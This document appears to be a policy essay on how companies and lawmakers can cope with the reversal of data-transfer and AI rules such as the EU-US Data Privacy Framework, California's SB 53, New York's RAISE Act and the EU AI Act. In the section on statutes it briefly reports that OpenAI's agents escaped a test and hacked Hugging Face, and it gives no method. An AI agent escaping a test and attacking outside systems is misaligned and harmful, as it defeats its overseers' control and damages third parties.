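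| The Court of Justice annuls the DPF | Confirm that the SCCs apply; move the CVs if the court objected to surveillance or remedies |
| A president revokes Executive Order 14086 | Redo the assessment at once, even though the DPF remains formally in force |
| Section 702 collection is due to end on 17 March 2027 | Check what Congress and the president have done, then revise the assessment |
| The Commission proposes another delay to the high-risk rules | Postpone spending that only those rules require; keep existing work |

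An Advocate General's opinion does not reliably predict how the court will rule. In 2015 the court followed Yves Bot's advice to strike down Safe Harbor, but it later rejected the advice to leave Privacy Shield for another case. Joe Jones's claim that judges in transfer cases have done "a 180" on the adviser, quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies cross-border data access, therefore overstates the record. Two cases are no basis for a prediction, so the company should use the opinion only as a reminder to check its fallback.

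Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises frontier developers to watch federal efforts to preempt or strike down New York's RAISE Act and other state AI laws.

### A test for the cost

Preparation pays if

*p* × *S* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a reversal, *S* is the switching cost that preparation would save, and *C* is the yearly cost of preparing.

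The history of the transfer frameworks gives a rough value for *p*. Safe Harbor lasted 15.2 years, Privacy Shield lasted 4.0, and the DPF had lasted 3.4 by early December 2026. That makes two invalidations in a combined 22.6 years, or roughly 9% a year. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one invalidation in five years would be more than a third.

The costs below are invented. Suppose a sudden exit from its US model would cost a Hanover company €900,000 if it were unprepared, mostly in emergency engineering and customer refunds, and €200,000 if it were prepared. Preparation would save €700,000 in that event and is worth up to about €62,000 a year, so it would be only narrowly worthwhile at €50,000 a year.

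Two invalidations are weak evidence for a yearly rate. If they occurred at random at a constant rate, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32% a year. The same preparation would then be worth between €7,500 and €224,000.

The rate probably wasn't constant either. Nobody successfully challenged Safe Harbor in its first 13 years, but then the Snowden disclosures gave critics evidence. If we count only from June 2013, the rate is about 20% a year and the preparation is worth around €140,000. The two rulings were also not independent, since the same complainant brought similar objections to the same court. And the company can't use an average rate to predict whether Latombe's appeal will succeed in 2027.

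It is therefore better to calculate the chance at which preparation breaks even, which here is €50,000 divided by €700,000, or about 7% a year. The managers only need to judge whether the true chance is above 7%, not whether it is 9% or 20%. They shouldn't use the same estimate for the repeal of an AI duty, which would happen for different reasons and might save them money.

### When the fallback has the same flaw

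Standard contractual clauses depend on the same US surveillance safeguards as the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so a company that uses both may lose both if those safeguards fail.

The cost test can account for this. Suppose that €5,000 of the Hanover company's yearly budget pays for SCCs and their upkeep, and €45,000 for a second model in Europe. Suppose also that SCCs would solve the whole problem in half of invalidations, and only the second model would work in the rest. Each measure then saves €700,000 in half of invalidations, so it is worth about €31,000 a year. The SCCs cost much less than that, but the second model costs more, even though the two together passed the test.

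If every invalidation also defeated the SCCs, they would save nothing, and the second model would be worth €62,000 a year, enough to pay for itself. Both past rulings concerned surveillance and remedies, so this possibility deserves more weight than an even split gives it. But SCCs were useful even after 2020, because they remained a valid instrument while companies reassessed their transfers. The Hanover company should sign them in any case, and keep the second model if it thinks the next ruling will again concern surveillance.

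A fallback is better if it would not fail for the same reasons as the original measure. For example, removing names from the CVs reduces the harm from surveillance, theft and accidental disclosure, whatever the Court of Justice decides about US law.

### Small firms and the strictest rule

Meeting the strictest rule everywhere would be wasteful for a small firm, and most small firms don't have to. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE, so the Hanover company can ignore New York's 72-hour deadline. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies as one reason it endorsed the law. Smaller frontier developers do have to report incidents, but SB 53 and RAISE penalise only large frontier developers for failing to report.

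The Hanover company will have its own deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents once the high-risk rules apply. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists them as 15 days for most serious incidents, ten if a death may be involved and two for some of the gravest cases. The company already needs a way to report personal data breaches within 72 hours under the GDPR, so it can make the same people responsible for reporting AI incidents.

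Even a large developer should adopt the strictest rule only where the extra cost is small. Preparing a report in two days instead of 15 mainly requires having someone on call. An annual independent audit, which Illinois will require of large developers from 2028, is a major expense. A company the law doesn't cover has little reason to buy one just because it is the strictest option.

Small firms can also reuse other people's work. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a free safety framework template that marks the legal text each passage comes from, so a company can see which passages to review if a law changes. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks can meet the New York requirements before writing new ones (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

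### The case for waiting

Companies that waited have often done better than those that prepared. Regulators rarely punished exporters that kept transferring data to the US after 2020, and the DPF eventually gave them a new legal basis. Suppliers that postponed their work on the AI Act's high-risk rules gained 16 months. Companies that built programmes around the first version of RAISE had to revise them when New York rewrote the law three months after the governor signed it.

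A company can therefore reasonably postpone expensive work on a duty whose details or date may change. It keeps its money while it learns what the final rule requires, and a standard or free template may appear in the meantime. It still needs to know how long the work takes so that it can start in time if the date holds, because a delay may become law only days before the deadline, as the high-risk delay did.

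The argument is much weaker for permissions, because a company can lose a permission on the day of a ruling. By then it is too late to sign contracts without rushing or to spend three months testing a model. Few companies will face a fine like Uber's, but a fallback clause costs so little that even a small chance of such a fine justifies including one.

Low odds of a fine also don't make a transfer lawful or protect the people whose data is sent. If the Hanover company keeps sending CVs to Virginia without a legal basis, it saves the cost of switching, while the applicants bear the risk that someone misuses their data. They had no part in the decision and will probably never hear about it.

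Frontier developers are less likely to escape attention than the thousands of companies that used Privacy Shield, because a regulator with a short list of companies doesn't have to wait for a complaint. New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements RAISE requires. In Europe, developers that don't follow the code of practice may receive more requests for information, according to the Commission guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

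## How can lawmakers write AI rules that last?

Lawmakers can make AI rules more durable by putting the core duties in a statute, letting an agency update the technical details, and deciding in advance what applies if part of the law fails. Each choice has drawbacks, and none can stop a court from striking down a law that violates fundamental rights or a later majority from repealing a law it opposes.

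### Statutes or executive orders

Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and his successor revoked it in a day. To repeal SB 53, the state's AI safety law, California's legislature would have to pass a new bill. The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework (DPF) depends on an executive order that is as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

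California now uses both instruments. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations that followed in November. Under these, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

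Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor can drop the plan. A company that received a shutdown order would probably challenge it in court, where the state would need a statute authorizing the order.

But a legislature is slow to correct a statute. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, yet the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Even with the company's support, only the legislature can widen the definition of a reportable incident.

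### Relying on another government's institutions

The European Commission based its adequacy decisions on US institutions that it could not protect. The AI Act relies less on foreign authorities. It normally requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation and answers to European regulators. Appointing a representative costs small foreign providers money, and the representative can hand over documents but can't change the model.

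Lawmakers can sometimes spare companies duplicate work by recognising another government's rules. California's SB 53 allows this for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules. A developer that opts in meets its California duty by following the federal rule, and violates California law if it breaks that rule. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule becomes too weak.

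This works like a small adequacy decision, but with a better fallback than exporters had in 2020. After a revocation, developers would go back to reporting to California.

The clause still has weaknesses. A federal agency can withdraw a guidance document without a vote in Congress. The federal rule also doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might not hear about an incident.

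### Treaties and bilateral arrangements

The DPF isn't a treaty. It combines a Commission decision with an American executive order, and either side can withdraw its part alone.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention commits countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. A country that ratifies it must give about three months' notice before leaving, and its departure doesn't end the treaty for the others.

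The duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention are vague, which makes it easier for many countries to join. Each country may apply the convention's obligations to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. No court enforces the convention, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A data treaty with the same exception would not have saved Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, because they failed over national security surveillance. The United States signed the AI convention under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't bind it to the obligations.

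A bilateral agreement can be more exact. The EU and the United States began negotiating the "Umbrella Agreement" on personal data in police and criminal cases in 2011. The EU insisted that Europeans be able to sue in US courts, and Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act in 2016 to allow this for some privacy violations. The agreement took effect in February 2017, six years after negotiations began. It did not cover commercial transfers or surveillance under Section 702, but it led Congress to pass a statute, which neither Safe Harbor nor Privacy Shield did.

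### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Treaties also have an advantage in EU law, because the Court of Justice can review them before they take effect. In *Opinion 1/15* (2017), the Court reviewed a draft agreement to give Canada data about air passengers from Europe. The data could reveal a passenger's travel habits, finances, diet and health. Canada would analyse it automatically before each flight arrived, to look for possible terrorists and serious criminals.

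A member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask for such an opinion. If the court objects, the agreement can't enter into force unless the parties amend it or the EU changes its treaties. Parliament asked in this case, and the court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted.

The court accepted much of the plan, including the transfer of every passenger's data and the automated analysis. Its *Press Release No 84/17* (2017) lists what had to change. Among other things:

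- Canada could not receive sensitive data, such as data on religion or health, without a much stronger justification.
- It could not keep everyone's data after they had left the country, only that of passengers who objectively appeared to present a risk.
- The models and criteria for the automated analysis had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.
- A court or independent body normally had to approve the use of a passenger's data during their stay.
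- Passengers had to learn when authorities used or disclosed their data, and an independent authority had to supervise the rules.

The negotiators therefore knew what to repair before anyone relied on the new agreement, but the process was slow. According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, the earlier arrangement expired in September 2009, and Canada promised to keep applying its protections voluntarily. The two sides signed the new draft in June 2014, Parliament's request reached the court in April 2015, and the court gave its opinion 27 months later. The EU and Canada did not sign a revised agreement until October 2024, so passengers depended on a voluntary promise for more than fifteen years.

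The early review is not available for adequacy decisions, because they are acts of the Commission and not agreements with another country. EU institutions and member states can ask the court to annul an adequacy decision, but by then companies will already be relying on it. Extending the early review to these decisions would probably require changing the EU treaties.

US federal courts decide only actual disputes, but some state courts also give advisory opinions. Colorado's governor or either house of its legislature can ask the state supreme court about an important legal question, and the court's answer might expose some faults in an AI bill. A federal court could still disagree about preemption or free speech.

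### Limiting the damage when a court strikes

Lawmakers use a severability clause to tell courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. SB 53 has one. If a court held that California can't make developers publish their safety frameworks because this forces them to speak, the law's incident reporting and whistleblower protections could continue.

Something similar happened to AB 587, a California law on social media. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech. The state gave up that requirement in a 2025 settlement, but companies still had to publish their terms of service.

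Severability doesn't help when the central provision fails. In both transfer cases, the Court of Justice found the rest of the Commission's decision inseparable from the finding that US protection was adequate. Striking down only part of a law can also leave one that no legislature would have passed, such as a duty without the exception that secured its majority.

Courts can also delay the effect of a ruling. Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court of Justice keep some effects of an annulled act. The court used this power in May 2006, when it annulled an earlier adequacy decision on passenger data sent to US border authorities but kept the decision in force until 30 September.

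The judges ruled against the EU in that case because it had used the wrong legal powers, and they did not rule on the privacy arguments. But the court can also delay the effect of a ruling when it finds a violation of rights. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, it found that the EU had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets without a fair hearing, but it kept the measure in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct it.

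The court refused to keep Privacy Shield in force temporarily because Article 49 of the GDPR already set out when transfers could continue without it. An emergency exception can therefore lead a court to deny companies a grace period, even if the exception is too narrow for most of them to use. Lawmakers who include such an exception should check that it would cover ordinary cases for a few months.

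Canadian courts have more experience with such delays. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada found that almost all of Manitoba's laws were invalid because the province had enacted them only in English. It kept them in force while the province translated them, since Manitoba would otherwise have had almost no law. Later, courts commonly suspended their rulings for about a year, even when a law violated individual rights. In 2020 the Supreme Court tightened the test. A government must now show that immediate invalidity would endanger a compelling public interest, and the court can exempt the person who brought the case from the delay.

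The Canadian approach might have given companies six months to change their contracts after Privacy Shield was struck down, while requiring Facebook to stop sending Schrems's data at once. Everyone else's data would have remained exposed during those months.

### Sunsets and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The Commission put one in its 2021 adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom because British law might diverge from EU law after Brexit. The decisions were due to expire in June 2025. The Commission extended them for six months while Britain changed its data law, then renewed them until December 2031.

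The deadline forced the Commission to examine British law again, whereas Safe Harbor had no deadline that required a review. But the extension came only days before the decisions would have expired, so careful companies had to prepare for them to lapse.

Whether a sunset clause is wise depends on who gains if nobody renews the rule. It suits a surveillance power, because the government has to justify the power again or lose it, as the lapse of Section 702 shows. It suits a safety duty less well, because companies can escape the duty just by blocking its renewal. If thousands of companies use a permission, lawmakers could keep it in force for a year after a decision not to renew it.

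A scheduled review is gentler because the rule stays in force. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air quality standards every five years. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) call it "planned adaptation" when a government commits in advance to gathering evidence and revising a rule, and they found few examples in American regulation. The EPA has often missed its deadlines, and campaigners have had to sue to get the reviews done. A review clause therefore works better if someone outside the government can enforce it.

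### What happens to the 10^26 threshold?

SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The total includes a model's original training run and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers. Biden's AI order used the same number.

On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

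A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose that a certain capability takes *C* operations today and that the requirement falls by a factor of *g* every year. It reaches a threshold *T* after

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*)

years. If *C* is 5 × 10^26, *T* is 10^26 and *g* is 3, that takes about a year and a half. A developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold.

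Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the law's compute threshold, but the main duties apply to each model separately. If it released a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, the law wouldn't require a transparency report for that model and would only encourage the company to report incidents involving it. Large developers often publish transparency reports anyway.

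In the EU, the same model would be at eight times the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that number without a new act of Parliament, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. This makes the rule easier to update but harder for developers to predict.

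California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

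These criteria partly favour the existing threshold, since a developer can plan how much computing it will use before training starts. Outsiders find that amount harder to check, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. The alternatives also have problems.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can plan it in advance | Covers fewer capable models as methods improve |
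| Annual revenue | Accountants can check it | Misses a start-up with a dangerous model |
| Pretraining loss | Tracks how well the basic model predicts text | Leaves out abilities added by reinforcement learning |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Measures automation of research directly | Depends partly on the developer's own judgement |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Closest to the actual risk | Developers can run them only once they have a model |

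Kaplan discussed pretraining loss as a basis for voluntary limits by AI companies, not as a legal definition, and found drawbacks even for that purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would have to check these figures before a law could depend on them.

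A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists 10^26 operations as one of several tests of a company's size, along with revenue, research spending and staff numbers. It would let a commission adjust that threshold. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission would also define how capable a company's AI must be for the law to apply. Its seven appointed members could react faster than the legislature, but companies would lobby them because they would decide which companies to regulate.

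As a compromise, California's legislature could let an agency lower the compute threshold within set limits and designate exceptionally capable models below it. This would preserve the advance notice that a threshold provides.

### Rules as experiments

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can still change how people use a technology but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, change is difficult and expensive. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the same dilemma in AI. Acting too soon may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

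One answer is to use early laws to gather evidence. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose those practices, so that the government can check their claims and write better rules later. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But the Hugging Face hack exposed a weakness in this approach, because a law that doesn't require such an incident to be reported collects too little evidence.

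In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), law professor Sofia Ranchordás examines laws that a government tries out for a limited time or on a limited group, then evaluates before extending. California could experiment with private oversight through SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations. A California Assembly committee analysis describes these organisations as "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

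While they last, such experiments treat similar companies differently. Their results may also become outdated quickly, because the models can change a great deal during a two-year trial. And if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a lenient verifier may win more business than a strict one.

### Should the rules last?

Lawmakers who try to write lasting AI rules may entrench their mistakes. California's SB 53 was only about a year old when the gaps in its incident definition and compute threshold became obvious. Critics of Colorado's first AI law would consider its repeal a success.

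The usual advice is to set duties, penalties and rights to complain in a statute and let an agency set numbers, forms and test methods. EU law draws a similar line by letting the legislature delegate only the non-essential parts of a law. The line is hard to apply because a seemingly technical detail, such as a compute threshold, can determine which models a law covers. An agency's power to change that threshold therefore needs limits.

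Flexibility is also more acceptable in some laws than in others. Updating a reporting form imposes a modest cost on companies, but letting a president secretly add new purposes for surveillance removes a protection that people were counting on. The Court of Justice requires clear and precise rules for interference with privacy, so lawmakers should set the limits of such powers in the statute.

One can also object to treating the fall of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield as a failure. For Max Schrems and others whose data crossed the Atlantic, the rulings were the legal system working as it should. Keeping either framework in place longer, even for a grace period, would have prolonged the violation of their rights.

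This objection is right about the rulings, but it doesn't justify the way the frameworks ended. The Commission described Safe Harbor's faults in November 2013 and left it in force for almost two more years. If the law had required the Commission to give six months' notice at that point and then suspend the framework, Europeans would have had protection sooner and companies would have had time to prepare.
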